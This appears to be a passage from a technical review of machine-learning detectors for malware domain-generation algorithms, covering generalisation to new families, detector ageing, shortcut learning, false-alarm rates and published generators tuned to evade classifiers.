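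|---|---|---|---|
| Matsnu | 333 | 0.501 | 0.891 |
| Rovnix | 284 | 0.515 | 0.805 |
| Gozi | 222 | 0.520 | 0.773 |
| Suppobox | 153 | 0.579 | 0.568 |
| Beebone | 66 | 0.498 | 0.749 |
| Ramdo | 51 | 0.973 | 0.980 |
| Ranbyus | 36 | 0.963 | 0.791 |
| Tinba | 32 | 0.968 | 0.867 |
| Conficker | 20 | 0.836 | 0.649 |
| Dyre | 7 | 0.779 | 0.974 |

The name-only results agree with those of 2016. The detector performed close to chance on Matsnu, Rovnix and Gozi, and was excellent on several families with random-looking names. Beebone again went completely undetected. This time a simple model based on pairs of adjacent characters also missed it, so the forest's perfect score in 2016 depended on its particular features.

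Resemblance to English doesn't explain all the scores. Dyre looks less like English than any other family in the table, yet the name-only LSTM scored only 0.779 on it. Dyre's names consist mostly of hexadecimal digits, and Woodbridge and colleagues had found its character frequencies extremely unlike those of other families. Conficker's lower score may simply be due to its short names, which give the detector few characters to work with.

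Registration data helped greatly with most of the English-looking families. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the combined model caught 95% of Matsnu's names. But much of this must come from how few generated names are registered. Curtin and colleagues found registration records for 91.7% of the legitimate names and 0.18% of the generated ones. By their calculation, a rule that flagged every name without a record would have caught 96.5% of generated names, with a false-positive rate of 8.3%.

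The operator's active server has a record, though a recent registration date might still reveal it. The records can also mislead a detector, and the combined model did considerably worse than the name-only LSTM on Ranbyus and Conficker.

### Leaving out one family at a time

The best results on unseen families come from Drichel, Schüppen and colleagues, who compared FANCI's random forest with three neural networks. These were the LSTM, a convolutional network that detects telltale short runs of characters anywhere in a name, and a residual network, which is a convolutional network with connections that bypass some of its layers. The legitimate names came from failed lookups at RWTH Aachen University.

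| Detector | Misses, family in training | Misses, family withheld | False-positive rate, family withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANCI's forest | 0.26% | 3.61% | 0.25% |
| LSTM | 0.03% | 2.69% | 0.17% |
| Convolutional network | 0.02% | 3.04% | 0.15% |
| Residual network | 0.02% | 2.83% | 0.13% |

The LSTM missed nearly ninety times as many names when the family was absent from its training data, but it still caught more than 97% of the names from these new families. This is strong evidence that detectors that use only the domain name can generalise to new families.

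However, the 2.7% miss rate is an average over 59 families. A detector that missed all of one family, more than half of another and nothing else would have the same average. It would protect reliably against most new malware but occasionally miss a whole family.

The test is also easier than it sounds because some families are near copies of each other. *Detecting Unknown DGAs without Context Information* (Drichel, von Brandt and Meyer, 2022) reports that the Vidro family also generates 79% of the names that Oderoor generates. Pykspa has two later versions that generate names in the same pattern. If one member of such a pair stays in the training data, the classifier has already trained on names much like those of the withheld member.

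A more demanding test withholds many families at once. *Design and Evaluation of a Generalizable Machine Learning System* (2026), from Telkom University, withheld 65 of 120. Its detector combines 24 groups of decision trees by majority vote and uses only 12 hand-made features. It reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.965, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If half the test names were generated and both kinds of error were equally common, that would mean about 98% accuracy. Like the forest's results in 2016, this suggests that a few general features can carry over to new families. However, the coefficient is calculated over all the names together, so it could be high even if the detector missed a small family entirely. The same paper found that only 26% of earlier studies had tested detectors across families.

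### Recognising that a family is new

Some classifiers also identify the family that produced a domain name, so the defender knows what malware to look for. These classifiers have one label for each known family and one for legitimate names, so they always mislabel names from a new family unless someone adds a "none of these" option.

Drichel, von Brandt and Meyer compared several ways to detect families absent from the training data. They withheld each of 94 families from training in turn and used the F1 score to measure how well a classifier labelled the withheld names as new. The best method averaged only 31.8%. Its score was above 80% for 14 of the families, but the median was 19.4%.

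The best-performing method was also one of the simplest. A residual network predicts which family generated a domain name, and a regular expression then checks whether the name's length, characters and ending are possible for that family. If they aren't, the classifier labels the name as coming from a new family.

Emotet shows why this pattern check often fails. Its names have 16 letters from a to y followed by .eu, and they all fit the pattern for Ramnit. When Emotet was withheld from training, the network labelled more than 90% of its names as Ramnit, and the check could not catch these errors.

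The network's confidence was a poor indicator of whether a name came from a new family. Drichel and colleagues tried labelling a name as new whenever the network was less confident than it had been on any correctly labelled training name from the family it proposed. This method scored 13.2%. The network was often confident about names from families it had never seen, as expected if those names look just like those of a known family.

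Most of these errors still let the defender block the domain, because the network usually assigned a new family's names to another malware family rather than to the legitimate class. The new names' resemblance to those of known families makes them easy to detect but hard to recognise as new. A security team would find the infected machine but might start looking for the wrong malware.

The number of names flagged is a further difficulty. Drichel and colleagues ran the method on 26 million different names from a month of failed lookups at the university, and it labelled 110,284 of them as new. They removed names with a repeated registered domain, because such names often come from faulty or unusual legitimate software, but 63,646 remained. They proposed clustering these, since a real DGA should produce many names that look alike.

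### Training on 2017–2019 and testing to 2025

Withholding a family from training doesn't show how a detector's performance changes over time. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) tested the effects of new families and the passage of time together. They trained detectors on domain names from 2017 to 2019 and, without retraining, tested them on names from each year from 2020 to 2025.

The generated names came from Plohmann's DGArchive and the legitimate names from two rankings of popular websites, Alexa and Tranco. The full collection has 149 million different generated names from 148 families, of which 133 are character-based and 15 are word-based. The training years include 65 of the families, and the other 83 appear only in the test.

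DRIFT is also the name of the detector that Lee, Jung and Jeong built to age more slowly. It uses two transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. One reads a name character by character, and the other reads it in fragments, which can be whole words. Training starts without labels, using three exercises:

- Some characters or fragments are missing, and the network has to fill them in.
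- The whole name is out of order, and the network has to restore it.
- The name may or may not be out of order, and the network has to tell which.

These exercises are meant to teach the network how domain names are put together before it learns to separate generated names from legitimate ones. The network then trains on labelled data, and a final layer combines the output of the two transformers into one decision.

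DRIFT missed 14.4% of the names from the 83 unseen families. Wizwand's benchmark listing, *DGA Detection on DGA Unseen-Families 2020–2025 (test)* (2026), gives the corresponding figures for three older designs. The convolutional network missed 25.5%, the transformer-based HMT 26.0%, and MIT, which combines convolutional layers with an LSTM, 27.9%.

DRIFT's advantage comes partly from its threshold for classifying a domain as generated. Its false-positive rate was higher than that of the three older designs in every year, reaching 9.7% in 2025 compared with 7.1% to 7.4% for the others. A fair comparison would set all four to the same false-positive rate.

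The convolutional network's result is far worse than in the test by Drichel, Schüppen and colleagues, where the same basic design missed only 3.0% of names from withheld families. Several differences could have contributed:

- Lee, Jung and Jeong withheld 83 families together, so a new family's closest relatives were often missing too.
- Their legitimate names were those of popular sites rather than failed lookups.
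- They removed endings such as .com and .eu, which Drichel and colleagues had found useful for detection.
- Their figure is a micro average, which favours large families.

Nobody has tested these differences separately. But a claim that a detector "generalises to unseen families" can evidently mean a miss rate of 3% or 25%, depending on the test.

Averages across all families, known and unseen, also hide large differences between families. Lee and colleagues report that DRIFT, which combines a character-based transformer with a fragment-based one, has a recall of 94% when every name counts equally but only 67% when every family does. It detected 24% of the names from Nymaim2, a word-list family with names such as remedies-nude, while each transformer alone detected about 2%. On Prometei, whose names look like xinchaoagcddf, the combination did worse than either transformer alone. It detected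 31% of the names, compared with 82% for the character-based transformer and 53% for the fragment-based one.

### How the detectors aged

The next table shows yearly results for three of the detectors, all trained only on data from 2017–2019. The LSTM is a reconstruction of the 2016 design.

| Test year | LSTM: misses | LSTM: false-positive rate | Convolutional: misses | Convolutional: false-positive rate | DRIFT: misses | DRIFT: false-positive rate |
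|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5.0% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 2021 | 6.0% | 3.6% | 7.9% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 2022 | 6.5% | 3.9% | 8.3% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| 2023 | 6.8% | 4.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| 2024 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| 2025 | 7.5% | 12.0% | 10.2% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 9.7% |

The LSTM's misses rose by half over the six years, while its false-positive rate more than tripled. Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table is over twenty times the 0.1% that Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez regard as the limit for practical use.

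The unlabelled exercises reduced misses. The full version of DRIFT missed 6.7% of generated names in 2025, compared with 8.2% for a version without the exercises. But the full version also had a slightly higher false-positive rate on legitimate names, 9.7% compared with 9.0%.

Lee and colleagues attribute the rise in false alarms to changes in how people name websites. About a third of a list of the million most popular sites is replaced within a year. DRIFT flagged legitimate names such as hexieshaanxi, which is Chinese in Latin letters, and jgpnis, an abbreviation for public transport in the Serbian city of Niš. It also flagged three-letter names such as mbm and hat, which are too short to contain much evidence either way. These examples show what kinds of names the detector misclassifies, but foreign words and abbreviations are not new, so they don't explain why false alarms increased.

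### The jump in 2024

Most of the deterioration happened between 2023 and 2024, when the false-positive rate roughly doubled for all three detectors in the table, after changing little in the previous three years. In the same year, the cumulative number of families in the data rose from 81 to 148, after rising by between one and six a year.

An increase of 67 families in one year looks more like a change in the archive, or in how it dates families, than a burst of new malware. About four-fifths of the 83 unseen families therefore entered the data in 2024, so the test on them is less a record of malware appearing gradually over six years than it first seems.

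The added families probably explain much of the rise in misses. They contributed few names, since the year's total of generated names grew by only about 5%, or one million. If the older families produced as many names as in 2023 and DRIFT missed the same share of them, it would have to miss about 42% of the extra million to produce the 2024 result. The same calculation gives about 19% for the LSTM, which had more false alarms. These rough estimates suggest that a small number of unfamiliar names caused most of the increase in misses.

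The new families cannot explain the jump in false alarms. Nobody had retrained the detectors, and the false-positive rate of an unchanged detector depends only on the legitimate names it classifies. Something about those names must have changed. The cause could be the drift that Lee and colleagues describe, though naming habits rarely change so abruptly.

A change in the sample of legitimate names could also explain the jump in the false-positive rate. The Alexa ranking ended in 2022, and the collection's legitimate names fell from 15.6 million that year to 4.7 million in 2023 and 1.9 million in 2024. A smaller sample doesn't in itself raise the false-positive rate, and the large drop in 2023 had little effect. But if the mix of sites also changed, a detector could seem to become outdated suddenly. A ranking compiled the same way every year would show how much of the jump was real.

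Drichel and colleagues found much slower ageing in their 2020 study, which tested their residual network on names recorded one month and 17 months after its training data. Between the two tests, its miss rate rose from 0.02% to 0.23%, while its false-positive rate barely changed, from 0.21% to 0.22%. Location affected false positives more than age did. A version trained at the university had a false-positive rate of 0.47% on failed lookups from Siemens, about three times its rate at the university. A detector may therefore need local examples of legitimate names even more than recent ones.

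### Retraining

Lee and colleagues concluded that retraining detectors every year, the obvious remedy for ageing, brings only short-lived improvement. They trained three of the older designs separately on each year's data, using 1.5 million generated and 1.5 million legitimate names for each year, and tested them on later years. Newer training data lowered error rates at first, but the detectors got worse again within a year or two.

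The jump in 2024 complicates this conclusion. The example detector was trained on data from 2023, and its first later test year is 2024, when the 67 families enter the data. It would do badly even if malware and websites had hardly changed.

They also compared two ways to keep a detector up to date, either training a new model every year on all the data collected so far or continuing to train the existing model with one pass through only the latest year's data. Both helped, but continued training generally worked better and took less computation. With continued training, DRIFT had the best F1 score in every test year, even though the yearly updates changed only its final layer and neither of its transformers.

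This suggests that most of what DRIFT had learned about names was still useful years later, and that mainly the boundary between generated and legitimate names needed to move. To move it, defenders still need correctly labelled examples from new families. DGArchive's labels depend on reverse engineering, so a name-only detector that relies on retraining still faces the delay it was meant to avoid.

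Akamai's *Adaptive AI Detecting Modern DGA Attacks* describes a detector that the company retrains when it detects drift. The detector was trained on about 20 million names, half of them generated. Some of the names come from Akamai's own DNS traffic in many regions and languages, which should help with the kind of legitimate name that DRIFT misclassified.

### General language models as detectors

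A user can ask a general language model whether a domain name looks generated without first training it on DGA families. Nine commercial models, given instructions alone or with a few labelled examples, were between 77.3% and 89.3% accurate, so even the best misclassified about one name in nine. The families were not necessarily new to these models, whose training text may well have included published lists of generated domains.

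Training a language model specifically for the task does not guarantee a better result. Lee and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the names from 2017 to 2019. In every test year, it missed about 19% of generated names and flagged about 20% of legitimate ones. Its performance was stable, but always much worse than that of the LSTM, a far smaller network. BERT, an older and smaller language model than Llama 3, started well, with a false-positive rate of 2.6% in 2020, but reached 11.8% by 2025. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and neither result gives much evidence about the strongest models available now.

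The commercial models performed worse on real DNS traffic, where harmless names often look suspicious. Chrome's random lookups are an extreme case, since a model that correctly classifies them as generated still raises a false alarm.

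## Why benchmark accuracy overstated real performance

A classifier can score above 99% either by learning what generated names have in common or by learning an accidental difference between the collections of generated and legitimate names used to build it. The second is called shortcut learning. A random split cannot reveal it, because the training and test names come from the same collections and contain the same accidental difference.

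### What the residual network had learned

In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) looked for shortcuts in the residual network from the 2020 study by Drichel, Schüppen and colleagues. They first rebuilt it using about 1.2 million names, half from 106 DGAs in DGArchive and half from failed lookups recorded at RWTH Aachen University in late 2017. The rebuilt network had an accuracy of 99.86%, a recall of 99.98% and a false-positive rate of 0.26%, very close to the original results.

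Drichel and Meyer then applied explanation methods, which estimate how much each character of a domain name contributed to a network's decision. They compared 20 methods and kept five. One of their criteria was whether the network's prediction collapsed when they deleted the characters that a method rated most important. They grouped similar explanations and examined the groups by hand, which led them to five biases.

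Three of these have the same origin. The legitimate names were complete lookups, including every subdomain that a machine had asked for. DGArchive lists names as the malware's algorithm produces them, which usually means one string of characters and an ending. This created differences in:

- the number of dots, which averaged 7.1 in legitimate names and 1.1 in generated ones
- length, since no generated name in the training data had more than 59 characters, while legitimate names could be much longer
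- the prefix "www.", which 3,382 legitimate names had, compared with 183 generated ones.

The prefix was rare in both classes, but the network still gave it a lot of weight.

The fourth bias was the top-level domain. Of the 413 top-level domains among the legitimate names, 274 never occurred in a generated name. A top-level domain is evidence of known malware, since many algorithms use only a few, but it reflects a choice by the malware's author rather than how the rest of the name was produced.

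The last bias came from the choice of legitimate names. About 7.6% of them were invalid, for example because the ending was missing or didn't exist. All the generated names were valid, since an operator can't register an invalid one. Many other legitimate names belonged to the university's own domain. The random split put some of these in the training data and others in the test data, so a network that learned to recognise the university's domain could label the rest correctly without learning anything about DGAs.

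Drichel and Meyer confirmed that the LSTM and the convolutional network had the same biases.

### Performance without the shortcuts

To remove the biases, Drichel and Meyer discarded invalid names and kept only one name for each registered domain. They then removed the parts of each name that had provided shortcuts, until only the label chosen by the domain's owner was left, such as rwth-aachen in bnxd.rwth-aachen.de. They retrained and retested the network at each stage.

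| What the network was given | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 99.86% | 99.98% | 0.26% |
| Valid names, one per registered domain | 96.92% | 98.07% | 4.24% |
| The same, without top-level domains | 95.42% | 97.95% | 7.13% |
| The same, without subdomains | 93.08% | 93.70% | 7.56% |
| Registered label only | 89.14% | 88.82% | 10.54% |

The overall error rate rose from 0.14% to 10.9%, about eightyfold. In the second row, the names are still complete and only their selection changed, but the false-positive rate rose more than sixteenfold. Much of the original result had come from legitimate names that were invalid or closely resembled names in the training data.

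The loss in recall varied widely between malware families. When the network was given only the registered label, it still caught every name from some families but missed every name from Redyms and Ud3. Drichel and Meyer therefore proposed running the original network alongside the one limited to the label, so that defenders don't miss whole families and can investigate when the two disagree.

The original false-positive rate is probably a fair estimate for that university in that month, since real failed lookups include invalid names and many variations on the local domain. The strict test counts each registered domain once, giving an obscure domain as much weight as one that accounts for thousands of lookups, so its 89% result does not establish the network's true accuracy.

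For a more realistic test, Drichel and Meyer trained the stripped classifier on university lookups from 2017 and the generated names known by then. They tested it on 311 million failed lookups from Siemens in April 2019 and about 1.2 million names that 46 DGAs generated that month. The computer network, the period and the mix of legitimate names all differed from those in training. Recall averaged 85.7% across the families, at a false-positive rate of 0.51%. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, recall was about 67%.

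The 2020 version had a similar false-positive rate on Siemens data, yet it missed almost no generated names in tests on data from 17 months after its training data. The tests differ in detail, but the shortcuts seem to have raised recall by roughly 14 percentage points.

### New dates and new seeds

Shortcuts can also come from the generated names. Names from the same algorithm may have much more in common when they also share a seed, and a random split puts names from every seed in both the training and test sets.

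Sivaguru, Choudhary and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of DGA Classifiers*, separated the training names from the test names by date and seed instead. They used names observed in DNS traffic from internet providers, schools and businesses around the world. Ten of the 15 malware families change their domains with time. For these, the researchers trained the classifiers on names from six days in July 2018 and tested them on names from 6 August. The other five families' domains don't depend on the date, so the researchers trained on about 80% of each family's seeds and tested on the rest.

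At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, four neural networks caught 97% to 98% of the names from the date-based families, but only 76% to 81% of those from the families with new seeds. A random forest caught 92% and 64%, respectively. Even these figures are slightly too high, because about one in seven generated test names had also occurred in training.

Banjori accounts for much of the loss. In the random split used by Woodbridge and colleagues, the LSTM caught nearly every Banjori name. When tested on names from new seeds, a closely related LSTM labelled 64% of Banjori names legitimate. Sivaguru and colleagues think different seeds probably give the names different letter frequencies. Simda had a similar problem, with 30% of its names labelled legitimate. So a family can be partly new to a detector even when its algorithm is in the training data, and an operator who changes a seed for ordinary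 reasons may produce names the detector handles badly.

The legitimate half of this test, which consisted of popular sites from the Alexa ranking, had a more serious flaw. Of its 792,278 names, 787,718 (99.4%) were also in the training data, labeled as legitimate. The false-positive rate of 0.1% therefore mostly measured how well the classifiers had memorized those names.

### Rare targets and false alarms

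Even an accurately measured false-positive rate of 0.1% would be a problem, because generated names are so rare. Suppose a network looks up 1,000,000 different names, of which 100 are generated, and a detector catches 90 of those. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate names, so only 90 of about 1,090 alarms, or 8%, are correct. At a rate of 0.01%, it raises about 100 false alarms, and 90 of about 190 alarms, or 47%, are correct.

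In general, if π is the share of names that are generated, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

precision = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π))

When π is very small, precision depends far more on f than on r. If the detector in the example caught all 100 generated names instead of 90, its precision at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would rise only from 8% to 9%. If it still caught 90, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be right. The 0.1% limit that Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez set for practical use is therefore quite lenient for a detector that raises an alarm for every suspicious name.

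In a benchmark with equal numbers of generated and legitimate names, the same detector would have a precision of 99.9% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Accuracy is also misleading, because a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate on the million names in the example.

Nobody knows the value of π for a typical network, so Drichel and Meyer tried a range of values in their Siemens test, from about 0.0036% to 0.36%. If the stripped network had a recall of 67% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% across that range, about 2% of its alarms would be correct at the bottom and about 70% at the top. The higher figure assumes all 46 DGAs are active at once. Drichel and Meyer stress that name-only detectors were never meant to support a decision based on a single domain.

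### One day of real traffic

Sivaguru and colleagues also ran two of their classifiers on a full day of traffic, 27 August 2018. They used only names that resolved to an address, because those could belong to an active command server. Of the 57.7 million different names, 7,416 were on lists of known generated domains. This rate of 129 per million is close to the 100 per million in the example above.

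The LSTM caught 6,068 of the known generated names, or 82%, but it flagged 839,212 names in all. Fewer than 1% of the names it flagged were therefore known to be generated. When Sivaguru and colleagues looked through the rest, they found many legitimate names, possibly a few hundred thousand, including those of content delivery networks and blogs. Some of the other flagged names may have come from DGAs that nobody had yet analysed.

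The rarity of generated names explains only a small part of this. At the benchmark's false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would have raised about 58,000 false alarms. If nearly all the unexplained alarms were false, the actual rate was about 1.4%, fourteen times as high. Only 774 of the flagged names were on the Alexa list, so the detector still did well on popular sites but badly on everything else. Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem, because the LSTM had given 44% of the flagged names the maximum score.

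Sivaguru and colleagues then replaced the Alexa names in the training data with a million random names from real traffic 17 days earlier. A few of these must have been malicious, but the LSTM's alarms fell by 83%, to 146,067, while it still caught 5,623 of the known generated names. Memorization explains little of the improvement this time, because a million names could make up at most 2% of the names in the test. The detector had learned more about what ordinary names look like, but fewer than 4% of its alarms matched a known generated domain.

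Both common sources of legitimate names therefore have drawbacks. Popular sites are a poor sample of the names that machines look up, and all of them are registered, while most generated names are not. Recorded lookups are more realistic, but they reflect the peculiarities of one network.

### A review of 38 papers

These weaknesses are widespread. In *Down to earth! Guidelines for DGA-based Malware Detection*, Cebere, Flueren and colleagues (2024) examined 38 papers on DGA detection against nine popular assumptions that must hold for the detectors to be practical. Some of the assumptions underlie the whole approach, and others concern the experiments or how defenders would deploy the detector. Cebere and colleagues conclude that most of the approaches have a "fragile basis".

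Lee and colleagues, who built DRIFT, cite the review on three points:

- Most studies shuffle names from a single period and split them at random, so they cannot show how a detector ages.
- Lists of popular sites contain some malicious domains, and some parked ones, which are registered but have no real site.
- Failed lookups, registration records and similar data are often unreliable or unavailable in practice, which is a problem for context-aware detectors.

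Contamination of popular lists is probably the least serious of these problems for a name-only detector. Lee and colleagues describe the proportion of contaminating domains as small, and Sivaguru's LSTM improved greatly when its training data became more representative but less clean. Random splits matter more, as the results for Banjori show.

Outsiders often cannot check a published score for such flaws. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez found that research on tuned generators and defences against them seriously lacks public code and standard datasets. Drichel and Meyer could analyse the residual network only because its code and the generated names were available.

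### Which scores can bear weight

Accuracy or AUROC measured on a random split is weak evidence of how well a classifier will perform on names from new generators or on legitimate names from another source. A false-positive rate measured on popular sites, like the one Woodbridge and colleagues reported, is even less reliable, since a similar LSTM did far worse on real traffic.

The most useful figure is recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate, measured on later traffic from a different network. By that standard, the best estimate here for a detector that uses only domain names and doesn't rely on shortcuts is Drichel and Meyer's 67% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

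Low scores are often more believable than high ones, because most of the flaws make detection look easier than it is. The LSTM missed every Matsnu name despite training on the family, so shortcuts evidently weren't enough to help it. For the same reason, the difference in detection between random-looking names and names made of words should remain once the flaws are corrected.

For families absent from the training data, the flaws can distort results in either direction. Drichel and Meyer withheld the Mirai family, whose names end in .online, .support or .tech. The network caught all the names ending in .online and .tech but none ending in .support, although the same algorithm had produced them all. It missed the .support names because no family in the training data used that ending. The .tech ending was just as unfamiliar, but its last two letters match Switzerland's .ch, which was far more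 common among the generated names than the legitimate ones. The endings therefore made detection look worse than it should for the .support names and better than it should for the .tech names.

On balance, though, the flaws probably inflate the results for new families. A new family's names also tend to be shorter than the university's lookups and to have fewer dots, so a network can detect them without learning anything about how they were generated. In the 2020 study, the residual network missed only 2.8% of names from withheld families. After Drichel and Meyer removed the shortcuts, the same design missed 11% of names from families it had trained on, and it is unlikely to do better on new ones.

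Even so, a detector can still recognise new families after its shortcuts are removed. Four of the DGAs in the Siemens test were unknown when the stripped network was trained. It caught every name from three of them, Ccleaner, Tinynuke and Wd, but only 15% of those from Nymaim2, a word-list family that DRIFT also detected poorly. In Sivaguru's day of traffic, 4,367 of the known generated names came from families outside the training data. The LSTM must have caught at least 3,019 of these, or 69%, even if it caught every name from the families it had trained on. But it also raised hundreds of thousands of false alarms, so the result is better evidence that detectors can recognise new families than that defenders could have used this one.

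## Generators tuned to evade classifiers, and the defences tried

### Unfamiliar names and misleading ones

Malware authors did not write the families in those tests to defeat the classifiers tested on them. Whether a classifier caught a new family depended largely on whether the family's names happened to resemble names in the training data. The designer of a tuned generator instead uses knowledge of a detector, or of the legitimate names that detectors accept, to produce names that will probably evade detection.

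In *MaskDGA*, Sidi, Nadler and Shabtai (2019) altered many of the characters in domain names from 20 malware families and tested the results on four neural networks. The networks' average recall fell from 98% to 78% when the alterations were random, and to 57.5% when they were chosen to mislead a classifier. Random alterations make a name unfamiliar without aiming it at any detector, so unfamiliarity accounts for about half of the loss here and tuning for the other half.

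### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the detector. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the detector's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect its score. A black-box attacker knows none of this, but may be able to submit names and see the verdicts, or train a substitute detector on public data and tune names against that. The substitute is useful because names that fool one classifier often fool another trained on similar data, an effect called transfer.

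Four published experiments make different assumptions about how much the attacker knows about the detector. In *DeepDGA* (2016), Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar tuned a generator against their own detector and then tried it on a different one. In *Detection of Algorithmically Generated Domain Names used by Botnets* (2019), Spooren, Preuveneers and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows which features the FANCI random forest uses. *CharBot* (Peck, Nie and colleagues, 2019) assumes the attacker knows nothing about the detector. In *MaskDGA*, the attacker trains a substitute detector.

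| Generator | What the attacker has | Where the names come from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDGA | A list of popular sites and a detector of the attacker's own | A neural network that imitates popular names |
| Spooren's generator | The target's list of features and a working copy to test against | Random choices weighted to resemble popular names |
| CharBot | A list of popular sites | Popular names with a few altered characters |
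| MaskDGA | Public examples of both kinds of name and a substitute detector | Names from an existing DGA with altered characters |

None of these attackers has the target's parameters. The 2026 review by Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez gives two of the attacks doubtful labels. It lists MaskDGA as a white-box attack, but MaskDGA uses the gradients of its own substitute model, which fits the review's definition of a black-box attack. It also lists Spooren's generator as a black-box attack, although the generator depends on inside knowledge of FANCI.

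### Names that imitate legitimate ones

DeepDGA is a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into domain names, and the detector learns to distinguish those names from the names of the million most popular sites. After each round, the generator adjusts to the improved detector. The random numbers can come from a shared seed, so the malware and its operator could compute the same list. The published examples include firiaps, thellehm and vietips.

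Anderson and colleagues tested these names on a random forest, which used hand-made features and had played no part in the tuning. Its training data held 10,000 names from each of ten malware families, 10,000 from DeepDGA and 10,000 popular sites. The forest detected 48% of DeepDGA's names, 85% of those from Pykspa, the next hardest family to detect, and at least 96% of those from every other family. The paper's text contradicts its table by listing Simda and Kraken as the next hardest, at 98%. The review appears to follow the text when it says that detection fell from 98% to 50%.

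The forest did badly on DeepDGA even though its training data included DeepDGA's names. A forest trained only to separate DeepDGA's names from popular ones missed just one in 14 of DeepDGA's. The names therefore differed from legitimate ones in ways that a specialised detector could learn much better than a general one.

Spooren and colleagues first compared two detectors on 26 malware families. For each family, they mixed 100,000 generated names with 100,000 legitimate ones taken from 2016 domain registrations rather than a popularity ranking. They removed endings and subdomains, which left 33 of FANCI's 41 features. On average, a random forest using these features was 93.8% accurate (93.7% in the paper's table), and the LSTM of Woodbridge and colleagues was 98.7% accurate.

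They then wrote a generator to produce names that share statistical properties with those of popular sites, and revised it several times after testing it on the forest. The first version picked letters at random and was easy to detect. The last version influenced 22 of the 33 features.

| Names tested | Random forest, accuracy | LSTM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 26 malware families, average | 93.8% | 98.7% |
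| First version of the generator | 98.7% | 100% |
| Last version of the generator | 59.9% | 85.5% |

Random guessing would be 50% accurate in this test, and both detectors had trained on names from the same version of the generator. The forest caught 60% of the names from the last version but also flagged 40% of the legitimate ones, too many for practical use. The LSTM caught 87% and flagged 16%. Enlarging the LSTM and training it for longer raised its accuracy to at most 86.5%.

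Woodbridge and colleagues favoured the LSTM because malware authors can easily design around hand-made features. These results partly support that argument. The forest's performance fell far more, but the LSTM still misclassified about one name in seven, compared with one in 77 for ordinary families, even though nobody had studied what it had learned. Hiding a detector's features from attackers therefore gives only partial protection.

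### Names with altered characters

CharBot generates domain names without a neural network by changing a few characters in the name of a popular site, much as a typing error would. Peck and colleagues tested it against FANCI, a second random forest called B-RF with 26 features, and a version of the LSTM that compensates for differences in family size. They trained all three on the names of a million popular sites and a million ordinary generated names.

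At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the LSTM caught 96.8% of ordinary generated names but only 5.6% of CharBot's, while B-RF caught 85.7% and 1.7% respectively. Peck and colleagues could not set FANCI to so low a rate, but at 1% it caught 74.5% and 3.1%. They also checked 500 CharBot names and found that none was registered, which matters because an operator cannot use a name that somebody else already owns.

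The simplest generator, CharBot, was among the hardest to detect. The same LSTM caught 34% of the names from DeepDGA, about 6% of those from CharBot and 4% of those from Spooren's generator. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez found the same pattern across the literature and suspect that researchers favour complicated generators when simple ones would work as well.

CharBot builds its names from names in the Alexa ranking, which also supplied the detectors' legitimate examples, so the detectors might have been unusually easy to fool. To test this, Peck and colleagues retrained them with legitimate names from real DNS traffic, of which only 537 in a million were also in the Alexa list. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the LSTM's recall on CharBot rose to 15%, but its recall on ordinary generated names fell to 82%. B-RF's recall on CharBot rose more, from 1.7% to 19%. All the detectors still missed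 most of CharBot's names.

MaskDGA alters names that an existing DGA has produced. It uses a substitute network to estimate which characters most strongly mark a name as generated, then replaces them. Sidi and colleagues deliberately made the substitute weaker than the classifiers under attack, which had more than twice as much training data. The attack still reduced the classifiers' average F1 score from 0.977 to 0.495. Long random names were the hardest to disguise. The average F1 score was still 0.77 on altered names from Corebot, compared with about 0.5 on those from Suppobox.

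The F1 figures are hard to interpret because Sidi and colleagues list no legitimate names in their test set and give no false-positive rate. The fall in recall to 57.5% is clearer. The review reports a much larger effect for MaskDGA, a recall of 5% at a false-positive rate of 1%, citing a 2020 version of the paper. The 2019 version has no result at a fixed false-positive rate.

Many of the names that MaskDGA altered contain underscores, including two of the five examples in the paper. Sidi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where underscores occurred in legitimate names but never in generated ones. MaskDGA relied on a shortcut of the kind that inflates benchmark scores. Registries accept only letters, digits and hyphens in names like these, so some of the measured evasion came from names that a botnet operator could not have registered.

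### Why a name alone is weak evidence

The only input to a name-only detector is a short string, and the attacker chooses every character of it. The string does not have to mean anything. Peck and colleagues contrast this with phishing, where an address must also deceive a human reader. A botnet's domain only has to be available to register and computable by both the malware and its operator, so its designer can choose names that look ordinary.

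How much could any detector learn from such a string? In a test with equal numbers of generated and legitimate names, accuracy depends on recall r and the false-positive rate f:

accuracy = ½ + ½ · (r − f)

For any two populations of names, r − f cannot exceed the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if the populations are statistically identical and 1 if they have no names in common. A better architecture can bring a detector closer to this limit but cannot raise it. A tuned generator lowers the limit by making its names more like legitimate ones.

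Spooren's results show how far a detector can fall below its ceiling. The forest's r − f was 0.599 − 0.401, or about 0.20, while the LSTM's was 0.871 − 0.160, or about 0.71. Both classified the same names, so the ceiling must be at least about 0.71. The names were still distinguishable from legitimate ones, but the forest came close to guessing because its features missed most of the available evidence.

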